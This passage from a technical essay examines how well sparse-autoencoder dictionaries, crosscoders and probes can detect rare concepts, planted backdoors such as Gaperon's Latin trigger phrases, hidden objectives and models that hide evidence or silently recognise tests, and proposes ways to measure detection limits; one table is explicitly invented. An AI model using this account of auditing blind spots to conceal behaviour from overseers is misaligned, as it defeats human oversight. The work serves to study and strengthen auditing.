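Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the latents indicate which facts the rule uses, and found that they did no better than chance. The dictionary probably had latents for most of the facts, since colours, prices and horsepower come up often in ordinary text. But the rule is a relation between facts and the answer, and the latents for a car's colour fire whether or not the colour affects the answer. A larger dictionary would not obviously help, because the dictionary lacks this relation rather than a rare concept.

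*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in answers to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

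An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without a tool for reading the model's activations. None of the three tools tested, one of which was a sparse dictionary, improved its predictions. The result held for agents built on models from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings. The agent in AuditBench was fairly weak, but a weak agent can't explain this failure.

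The tools' output nearly always described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but almost never stated that one caused the other. So these results concern explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed, and are not evidence that a dictionary would miss it in a search.

How a behaviour is planted also affects how easy it is to detect. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in two small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit showed up about equally often. They then compared four ways of reading the models' internals, leaving sparse dictionaries out of the main comparison because the dictionaries gave little valid signal. The results still varied widely with the training method, and habits worked into the model's regular training were often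 harder to read than habits added afterwards. A detection limit measured on one kind of planted model may therefore not hold for another.

### A backdoor at a known frequency

Most of these tests don't vary how often the behaviour occurs in the dictionary's training text, but Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) varied it in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models that learned two backdoors during pre-training. A backdoor is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", Gaperon continues an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes it switch to German.

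They trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents for the 8-billion-parameter model, each on 4 billion tokens. They used three versions of the training text, in which examples with a trigger made up zero, about 0.02% (as in the model's own pre-training) or about 1% of the text. They then looked for the latent that best distinguished the end of the trigger from other text. The table gives its F1 score at two layers.

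| Triggered examples in the dictionary's training text | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

If a triggered example is between 100 and 1,000 tokens long and contains the trigger once, we estimate that at a share of 0.02% the trigger ends at one token in every 500,000 to 5 million. The larger dictionary's 1/N threshold is one token in 131,000, so the trigger was about 4 to 40 times too rare. At a share of 1%, the trigger was above the threshold. The results at layer 26 fit the rule, with weak detection below the threshold and strong detection above it.

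At layer 15, a good detector existed even when the dictionary had no triggered examples to learn from. Apparently, a latent that the dictionary had learned for something else responds to the state that the trigger creates. When triggered examples made up 0.02% of the training data, the trigger may also have got its own latent because the model represents it strongly.

These scores are close to a best case. Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger, and each score comes from the best latent across several dictionaries. With 0.02% triggered examples, the median dictionary's best latent for French at layer 15 scored only 0.32. An auditor who didn't know the three Latin words would almost certainly have no text containing them, so even a perfect latent would not activate.

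The study has a good negative control, about 100 million tokens of ordinary text without the trigger. If the latent that scored 0.946 for French fired on every trigger, it also fired falsely about 570 times, or once per 175,000 tokens. In text where the trigger appears once per 10 million tokens, it would fire falsely about 57 times for each real trigger.

A model can also fail to learn a planted behaviour because it sees too few examples. The developers of Apertus, another open model, put 50 poisoned conversations into its pre-training text and repeated them twice. In preliminary tests, Antoun and colleagues could not reliably trigger the behaviour in the released models, perhaps because there were so few examples.

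### How common the planted behaviours were

| Behaviour | Share of the planting text that shows or describes it | Share of the dictionary's training text |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, rebuilt in Llama | 100% of the first stage | None |
| Bad advice, GPT-4o | 5% to 100% | None, but villains are common |
| AuditBench, chats | 50% | None |
| AuditBench, documents | 100% | None |
| Pando's rules | 100% | None |
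| Gaperon's backdoors | About 0.02% | None, 0.02% or 1% |

AuditBench's training chats showed the planted behaviour about 500,000 times as often as a model that misbehaves once per million conversations would. The comparison is loose, because a behaviour's share of the training text differs from how often the finished model shows it. But apart from the backdoors, every planted behaviour was so common in the text used to plant it that rarity there can't explain a failed search. The dictionaries, however, were mostly trained on text with no examples of the behaviour. These tests don't cover the case in between, where a dictionary's training text contains a behaviour at a low but known frequency. Only the backdoor study comes close, and its searchers knew what they were looking for.

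A detection limit exists only if the hit rate rises towards 100% as the target becomes more common. With chat and a dictionary, AuditBench's agent found roughly a third of behaviours that its models had learned from thousands of examples. It succeeded only half of the time even on the example chosen to show the dictionary at its best. If a search's hit rate levels off at 50%, it has no f95, and a larger dictionary won't give it one. The 90% chance of recognition in the earlier auditor example looks optimistic for an agent of that kind.

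Most of the tests also have no blanks, meaning models without a planted behaviour. All 56 models in AuditBench have one, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without losing points, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often an auditor reports faults that aren't there. Anthropic's blind audit of five models was better designed because it included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage the company. But with only two blanks, even an auditor who cleared both could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 78% (at 95% confidence).

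### Dictionaries in system cards

Companies also examine the internals of models without planted faults, and report some of this work in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. The card also describes experiments that suppress the model's representations of being tested and observe how it behaves in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

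Anthropic used a sparse dictionary to examine the model covered in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the dictionary was trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through a version of the model saved during or after its later training. Some of its latents represent strategic manipulation, getting around security and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic identified important latents by estimating how much each one affects the model's output.

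A dictionary trained on a later version of the model, unlike the one in AuditBench, can have latents for features that formed late. But the latents named in the summary are broad, and a latent for strategic manipulation doesn't show that the dictionary has one for a particular kind of manipulation that the model rarely uses.

Estimating which latents affect an output works best when there is already an output to explain. An investigator who has seen a model hide evidence of its actions can estimate which latents contributed, though the explanation will have a gap if the dictionary lacks one of them. An incomplete dictionary can still help explain behaviour that someone has observed, but it can't show that a model has no tendency to hide evidence.

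## Finding rarer concepts without a larger dictionary

More latents would fill some of the gaps, but reaching concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take thousands of times the compute used for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Methods that need less compute keep the dictionary small and change its training text, its loss or the activations it reconstructs. BeFOND, the learning rule in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, also recovers more rare features at a given dictionary size, and nested dictionaries reduce absorption, but neither can find a concept that is missing from the training text.

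### Training on text about one subject

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) proposed specialized SAEs, which are trained on text about a single subject. For Google's small model Gemma 2B, they started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents already trained on general web text. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed set to search the web text for similar passages, and collected 13.9 million tokens. Then they continued training the dictionary on those tokens only.

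To test whether this helped with rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent makes most likely to come next and counted a token as covered if it appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than a dictionary that had continued training on unselected web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This measure is indirect, since a latent can make the word "boson" more likely without firing on every text about bosons.

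Searching by meaning, with a model that compares the content of passages, gave better dictionaries than searching for shared words. Dictionaries built with the word search did especially badly when tested on physics questions and answers instead of papers. Adding several passes over the seed set improved the results on papers but worsened them on questions, probably because the dictionary learned the format of the seed text.

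Their best-known result is on a different task, where a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues found the latents that the classifier relied on, switched off those related to gender, and measured accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as male nurses. This accuracy was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with dictionaries specialized on 8 million tokens, which they had retrieved using five biographies. When they also retrained the classifier afterwards, the difference shrank to half a point (89.0% against 89.5%).

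I would not read this as evidence about rare concepts, because gender is one of the most common concepts in biographies. Marks, the Anthropic researcher who ran the hidden-objective audit, has pointed out that deleting gendered words also works well on this task. In a more relevant variant of the experiment, the general dictionaries kept only an eighth of their latents. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 48.6%, and specialization raised it to 78.8%, so specialized text seems to help most when latents are scarce.

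### What a thousandfold enrichment gains

The amount by which retrieval enriches a concept is

enrichment = share of the concept's occurrences kept / share of the text kept

If a search keeps 0.1% of the text, including every passage with the concept, the concept becomes 1,000 times as common in the kept text. If the search misses half of those passages, it becomes 500 times as common.

Under the 1/N rule, a dictionary with 16,384 alive latents has a threshold of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ in the text it learns from. If that text is enriched 1,000-fold for a chosen subject, the threshold corresponds to 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ in general text. This is slightly below the threshold of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 11.7 million alive latents. Within that subject, the small dictionary would detect concepts about as rare as those detected by a dictionary 700 times its size.

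The table shows the same calculation for rarer concepts and the number of examples in a retrieved set of 13.9 million tokens, assuming the search finds every occurrence.

| Frequency in general text | Latents needed, general text | Latents needed, enriched text | Examples in 13.9 million enriched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1,000 | 13,900 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,390 |
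| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 100,000 | 139 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 1 million | 14 |

Retrieval lowers the number of latents needed, but it does not create examples. A set of 13.9 million tokens enriched 1,000-fold has to come from at least 13.9 billion tokens of general text, which contains only 14 examples of the concept in the last row. Finding 1,000 examples would require searching a trillion tokens.

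The latent counts are probably optimistic too. The 1/N rule comes from general text, and physics papers use "the" and the comma about as often as other text does, so those features still take up latents. Retrieval also enriches every other physics concept, so rare physics concepts still compete with common ones for latents.

### Dictionaries for one domain, and add-ons

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, with no general text, using one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while the examples listed for a Gemma Scope dictionary on the same kind of text included latents for the words "often" and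 "get".

They also examined the reconstruction error. If a linear map can predict part of the error from the activation, that part probably contains features that the dictionary could have learned but didn't. The medical dictionaries left less error of this kind, and O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because rare features contribute very little to the variance or to the error, as the test by Korznikov and colleagues showed. A dictionary could therefore do well on both measures and still miss most rare features. A medical concept that occurs once per 10 million tokens of this text would have had about five training examples.

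A dictionary trained on one domain also represents other text poorly. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) continued training a general dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates. The variance it explained rose from about 70% to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text.

Their alternative is to leave the general dictionary unchanged and train a small second one, with 1,024 latents, to reconstruct only what the first one misses on the new domain. If e is the error of the general dictionary, the new one minimises

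‖e − ê‖² + sparsity penalty

where ê is its own reconstruction of that error. Features that the general dictionary already reconstructs well contribute little to e, so they hardly compete for the new latents. Explained variance on the debates rose to 77%, and on chemistry text it rose from 57% to 72%. On general text, the scores changed by less than 1%. The two dictionaries together use about five more latents per token than the general one alone, which accounts for some of the gain.

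Each add-on was trained on a billion tokens from its domain. That much text is easy to find for Russian or chemistry, but an auditor would struggle to find as much about models that hide their abilities. Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, not which rare concepts got a latent, so how much an add-on lowers the detection threshold is still unknown.

### A loss that favours badly reconstructed tokens

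Even in well-chosen text, ordinary training minimises the average loss and so favours the more common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over a batch of N tokens with

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) )

Here Lᵢ is the usual SAE loss on token *i*, and t is the tilt. The objective approaches the ordinary average of these losses as t approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as t grows.

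The tilt changes how much each token influences the training step. Token *i* gets a weight of exp(t Lᵢ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the batch. If one token in a batch of 4,096 has a loss of 2, because it contains a rare concept without a latent, and all the others have a loss of 1, the rare token gets 0.02% of the weight under the ordinary average and 84% with t = 10.

The tilt gives more weight to tokens with high loss, and rarity is only one cause of high loss. If the batch also contained a token of garbled text with a loss of 3, that token would get 22,000 times the weight of the rare concept. However strong the tilt, the dictionary can't learn anything about the rare concept from a batch that doesn't contain it.

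Muhamed and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 64 latents on a tiny model trained on children's stories. One was trained with a tilt so large that in effect only the worst token in each batch counted. It reconstructed rare tokens better than the other but had a slightly higher average error. On the physics text, dictionaries trained with more tilt devoted a larger share of their coverage to rare tokens. The coverage curves are all scaled to end at the same total, so they show how coverage is divided between common and rare tokens but not how many rare tokens gained a latent.

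The tilted latents fired on more tokens than ordinary ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of them predicted their firing better. The paper describes this as trading precision for recall, because the latents catch more cases but are less specific. It also reports that tilted training takes more computation, can be numerically unstable and may converge more slowly.

Whether this trade suits an auditor depends on how much she can read. Suppose she searches 10 million tokens for a concept that occurs once per million. A narrow latent with 40% recall that fires falsely once per million tokens would give her 14 passages, four of them real. A broader latent with 80% recall that fires falsely once per 100,000 tokens would give her 108 passages, eight of them real. The broader latent is better if she can read all 108, but if she only has time for 14 of them, she should expect to find about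 one real case.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor often cares more about what a model's latest training added than about everything the model represents. She can then run the earlier and later versions of the model on the same text, which gives two activations for each token, x from the earlier version and x′ from the later one. A feature that is equally strong in both cancels out in the difference x′ − x.

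Training a dictionary on the difference between a model's activations before and after further training can remove most of the competition from common concepts. Suppose a common feature occurs on one token in 100 with strength 10, and the further training added a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 with strength 5. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for the common feature lowers the average reconstruction error on the full activations by 1, which is 4,000 times the 0.00025 from a latent for the new feature. If the further training changed the common feature's strength by only 1%, a latent for it lowers the error on the difference by 0.0001, and a latent for the new feature lowers it 2.5 times as much. If the change were 10%, the common feature's latent would again lower the error more, by a factor of 40. The method should therefore work best after brief, narrow training.

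Stage-wise comparison is one way to look for rarer concepts without a larger dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes it as continuing to train an earlier model's dictionary on the later model and tracking how the latents change. Common features already have latents, which should need to change little.

Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learn one dictionary for both models at once. Each latent has a single firing strength but two directions, dᵢ for the earlier model and d′ᵢ for the later one. After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two:

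rᵢ = ‖d′ᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 means that only the later model does.

An ordinary crosscoder doesn't remove the competition, though, because it still has to reconstruct both activations in full. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, show that such crosscoders spend their few active latents on shared features and often miss what narrow training added. Their version adds a second loss for the difference itself:

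‖(x′ − x) − Σᵢ fᵢ(d′ᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents reserved for changes. The other 20% represent shared features and can't help with this term. They also have each version of the model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, which adds text likely to bring out the change.

The method was tested on ten models with planted changes, such as a false belief about the right oven temperature for cakes, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. The dictionaries were small, with about 17,000 to 20,000 latents. For each model, the team examined the three reserved latents with the most lopsided directions. A test succeeded if strengthening or weakening a latent changed the planted behaviour and the latent's top examples fitted that behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten models, a variant that sets aside latents for shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders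 succeeded on four or five.

The planted changes were probably easy to find, since narrow training leaves clear traces in activation differences (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). Kassem and colleagues found that an existing method with no dictionary, in which an agent studies these differences and questions the model, did about as well as theirs on most of the behaviours and better on one. By default, the dictionary's training text also included the data used to plant the changes, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

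Comparing the models also requires the behaviour to occur in the sampled replies. If the later model misbehaves in one reply in a million, a sample of 100,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

Related designs change what the dictionary has to explain. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues for training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the models' activations, because someone looking for a backdoor wants to find what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models by reserving some latents for each. It found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Neither subject is rare, but the example shows that comparing models can reveal differences that nobody specified beforehand.

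### False alarms in a comparison

A crosscoder can also show a difference between models that doesn't exist. Its sparsity penalty usually applies to both directions of a latent, so the earlier calculation for a single latent holds for each model separately. With λ = 5, a feature of strength 10 in the later model and 2 in the earlier one would get no direction in the earlier model, because 2 is below λ/2. Training would appear to have created the feature when it had only strengthened it. In another artefact, called decoupling, a shared concept gets two latents, one for each model, and each looks exclusive to its model. For these reasons, Kassem and colleagues use BatchTopK instead of the penalty.

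They also ran a blank, which is still unusual in this field, by applying their method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The values of rᵢ for the reserved latents all stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations, so there is no difference to misread. A harder blank would compare a model with a version that had received harmless extra training. An auditor would want to know how often the method flags something alarming in that case, since every real model has had further training of some kind.

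### Probes for a concept that has a name

An auditor who knows which concept she is looking for may not need a dictionary. She can train a linear probe on examples with and without the concept. The probe has to represent only that concept, so the 1/N rule doesn't apply, and the limit depends on the number and quality of the examples. The rough formula used earlier for recovering a direction gives a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 1,000. Finding 100 examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, but someone could write 100 examples in an afternoon.

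Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a probe restricted to a few latents to do better on the new jailbreaks because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

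The result was the opposite. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks, while the best single latent from Gemma Scope did worse. Training the dictionary further on chats narrowed the gap, as expected from the refusal study, but did not close it. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

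The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that it does but the dictionary failed to learn it. They say the result counts against dictionaries as a practical tool in either case. The dictionary did help the team find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, though they think they could have found these without it.

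Probes seem most likely to perform poorly when examples are few or one class is much rarer than the other, as is usual with rare behaviour. Smith and colleagues cite parallel work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) that tested these conditions, along with mislabelled data and shifts between training and test data. Probes on dictionary latents performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

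Marks argues that poor results in such experiments are weak evidence that a dictionary is incomplete, because he expects that even a perfect dictionary might not yield probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. I think he is right about completeness, but if a labelled dataset exists, an ordinary probe still works at least as well as one built from a dictionary.

The usual reply is that dictionaries are for finding concepts that nobody has thought to name. *Position* argues this, and one of the DeepMind researchers agreed in a later exchange that finding unknown unknowns remains promising. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding such concepts. He sees more value in problems where the concept is known but no data isolates it, such as telling whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks its user believes. An ordinary probe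 also fails in those cases, because any example of one concept would also be an example of the other.

A probe can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If it flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, and the behaviour occurs in one conversation per million, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

### What the laboratories are doing instead

No laboratory appears to have announced plans in 2026 for much larger dictionaries. After its probing results and several similar failures elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave its SAE work lower priority in March 2025. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team said it should have started measuring progress by performance on practical tasks sooner, instead of by how well dictionaries trade off sparsity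 against reconstruction.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how models work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

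Some newer tools have no fixed list of latents, so the 1/N rule doesn't apply to them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description can combine common words to express a rare idea. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description might leave out a faint concept for the same reason a dictionary does.

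Other researchers have returned to studying individual neurons, which requires no dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that networks do not need to be untangled before they can be interpreted. If so, the detection threshold is a limitation of the dictionary, not the model.

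### Guessing where to look

Specialized text needs a seed set, an add-on needs a domain, and a probe needs labelled examples, so all three require someone to suspect something first. An auditor with no suspicion could instead sort all text into 1,000 subjects and train a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each. Together the dictionaries would have 16.4 million latents and a threshold of about 6.1 × 10⁻⁸, the same as the 1/N rule gives for a single general dictionary of that size. Training them all would take about a thousandth of the compute needed for the single dictionary, because each would be trained on only a thousandth of the text. But many latents would duplicate one another, since every subject uses the same grammar, and someone would still have to read millions of descriptions.

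Comparing models requires less guesswork, because researchers only have to guess which stage of training to examine and which prompts to use. The fake web searches that Williams and colleagues found are a good test case, because nobody would have written a seed set for a chatbot that uses its browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had searched. At the rate they measured, 100,000 ordinary replies would contain about 35 examples. That would give a comparison with an earlier model some chance of finding the behaviour, provided that the earlier model didn't share it.

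## How to measure and state a detection limit

How much an auditor can learn from a search that finds nothing depends on the search's detection limit, whether the search used a huge dictionary, a specialised one or a comparison of two models. A dictionary's makers could measure that limit before anyone relies on the dictionary. They would have to write down what counts as finding a concept, search for absent concepts and for concepts present at a range of frequencies, and fit a curve to the results. Nobody seems to have done all of this for one dictionary, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

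### Fixing the match rule

The makers should fix the match rule before they see any results. Templeton and colleagues' rule, for example, gives the judge five candidate latents for each concept, and allowing more would produce more false matches. If the judge has a 1% chance of accepting a wrong latent, five candidates produce a false match in about 5% of searches, and 1,000 candidates would produce one almost every time.

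The descriptions are a weaker point. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had one language model describe about 250 latents per experiment and another score how well each description predicted when the latent fired. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in one of their four scores, and the design of the dictionary for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but on three of the four scores, the ten best latents from two different draws overlapped only about as much as expected by chance.

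Chanin also found that the average explanation score for one Gemma Scope dictionary was steady, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five repeats. But a coverage test consists of verdicts on individual latents, so the makers should repeat each verdict with several draws and report how often the verdicts agree. They also need enough text. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten examples per latent, they could test 51% fewer latents on an 8-billion-parameter model. Collecting ten examples of a latent that fires once per 10 million tokens takes 100 million tokens.

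### Blanks

The most direct blank is a concept the model can't represent, such as an invented town. The dictionary's makers mix invented names with real ones and run the full search without telling the judge which are which. The dictionary may well have a latent for fictional places, and a blank should expose a judge lenient enough to accept it. A quicker version shows the judge the five latents for praseodymium and asks whether any of them matches neodymium. If 60 blank searches produce no match, the false-alarm rate is below about 5%, at 95% confidence.

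In the tests with 16,384 artificial features, the dictionary was too small to track some of the features, and Chanin used these as negative controls. A good benchmark should not reward a dictionary for them. One benchmark switches off latents and measures the damage to a set of classifiers. Its scores followed the dictionaries' true quality more closely on the controls than on the features the dictionaries were supposed to have learned.

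Another kind of blank replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models randomised in this way. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the explanation scores were close to those for the trained models. The latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to describe. The main score was also the one that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change they tried, so the score itself may be bad at distinguishing trained models from random ones.

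This matters for the 1/N rule because the concepts it is based on all have one-word names. A dictionary for a random model might have a latent for the word "gold" even though the model contains no information about gold. If the coverage curve for a random model looked like the curve for Claude 3 Sonnet, the match rule would be detecting words, not concepts. The makers should compare the two curves, which nobody appears to have done.

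One can also keep the real model and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. The table shows their results for one design, averaged over three runs. The probe score measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other outputs about Paris.

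| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Firing patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Some of these are not true blanks. The dictionary in the second row had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting directions, which still lets a latent reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, far above chance. In the third row, the latents can still learn when to fire. The last row comes closest to a blank, but its probe accuracy still beats guessing by more than 60% of the trained dictionary's margin, and about 30% of the latents in that kind of dictionary got explanation scores above 0.7. If a maker reports only the trained dictionary's probe accuracy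 of 0.72, readers can't see that random latents reach 0.64.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* subtracts an untrained baseline from its matching score, which removes the advantage of having more latents to choose from. A detection limit would also require the spread of the untrained scores, to set the cutoff that only 5% of blanks exceed.

As another control, the same study checked whether editing one attribute of a bird in a photograph affected the latents matched to its other attributes. Those latents should have stayed as they were, but they switched on or off in about 21% of cases. Imperfect edits may explain some of this drift, which the study describes as low, but that rate would be very high for an auditor looking for something rare.

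For behaviours, the hardest blank is text that shares the vocabulary of the behaviour without showing it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few words associated with each latent, such as "wait", into text with no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. A language model then wrote counterexamples for the remaining latents, and none of those latents tracked reasoning reliably. An auditor looking for a model that hides its abilities should therefore include, among the blanks, stories about exams, secrets and robots in which nobody hides an ability.

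### False alarms across many searches

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, along with deeper ones that correcting for the number of tests would not fix. It reproduces the basic error with a language model with random weights.

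When an auditor searches for many concepts and the model represents few of them, most of her finds can be wrong. Suppose she searches for 1,000 dangerous concepts, the model represents ten of them, and her search meets the usual laboratory standard of a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. She will report about 59 finds, and about 50 of them will be wrong, so the false discovery rate (the share of reported finds that are wrong) is 84%.

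Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, shows one way to control this rate, using decoys called knockoffs. Each latent gets a decoy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the label, here whether a film review is positive. A classifier then receives the real latents and the decoys together. Write W for the size of a latent's weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of large negative values of W estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

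(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Of the 512 latents tested on Pythia-70M, 129 passed, and on average no more than about 13 of these should be false positives. The test may have lacked the power to detect relevant signal in the other 75%, though Enkhbayar concludes that they carry none. The bound on false positives assumes that the latents' activity is normally distributed, which is a rough fit for latents that are usually zero.

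The method currently does little for rare concepts. The 512 latents were the most active of 32,768, and the test used 4,096 sentences. If the sentences averaged 20 tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens would most likely not have fired during the test.

### Known positives at graded frequencies

To measure a hit rate, a dictionary's makers need concepts that the model certainly has and that appear in the dictionary's training text at known frequencies. They can count how often natural concepts occur, as Templeton and colleagues did, or plant their own. For example, they could invent 200 towns, train the model on documents about them, and mix passages about each town into the dictionary's training text at a chosen rate. If they planted 40 towns at each of five frequencies from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, with 50 tokens per passage, the planted text would be only about 0.3% of the total.

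Here are made-up results for such a series.

| Frequency | Towns with a matching latent, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 39 |

The S-shaped curve used earlier for coverage becomes a straight line if we plot the log odds of success against log frequency:

log(P / (1 − P)) = k · log(f / f50)

This is an ordinary logistic regression. For the data above it gives k = 1.54 and f50 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The 95% point, 19^(1/k) times f50, is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, with an interval from 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The 95% point is much less certain than f50 because few towns fail at high frequencies, so the makers should plant extra concepts at those frequencies.

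The formula assumes that the hit rate reaches 100%, but the AuditBench results cast doubt on this. The fit should therefore allow the curve to level off below 100%. If it levels off below 95%, the makers should report that the search has no f95. Finding 59 out of 59 common concepts would show, at 95% confidence, that the hit rate reaches at least 95%. Blanks matter at the rare end of the curve. If 2% of invented towns get a match, the single success at 10⁻⁸ may well be false.

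### Why f50 is too lenient

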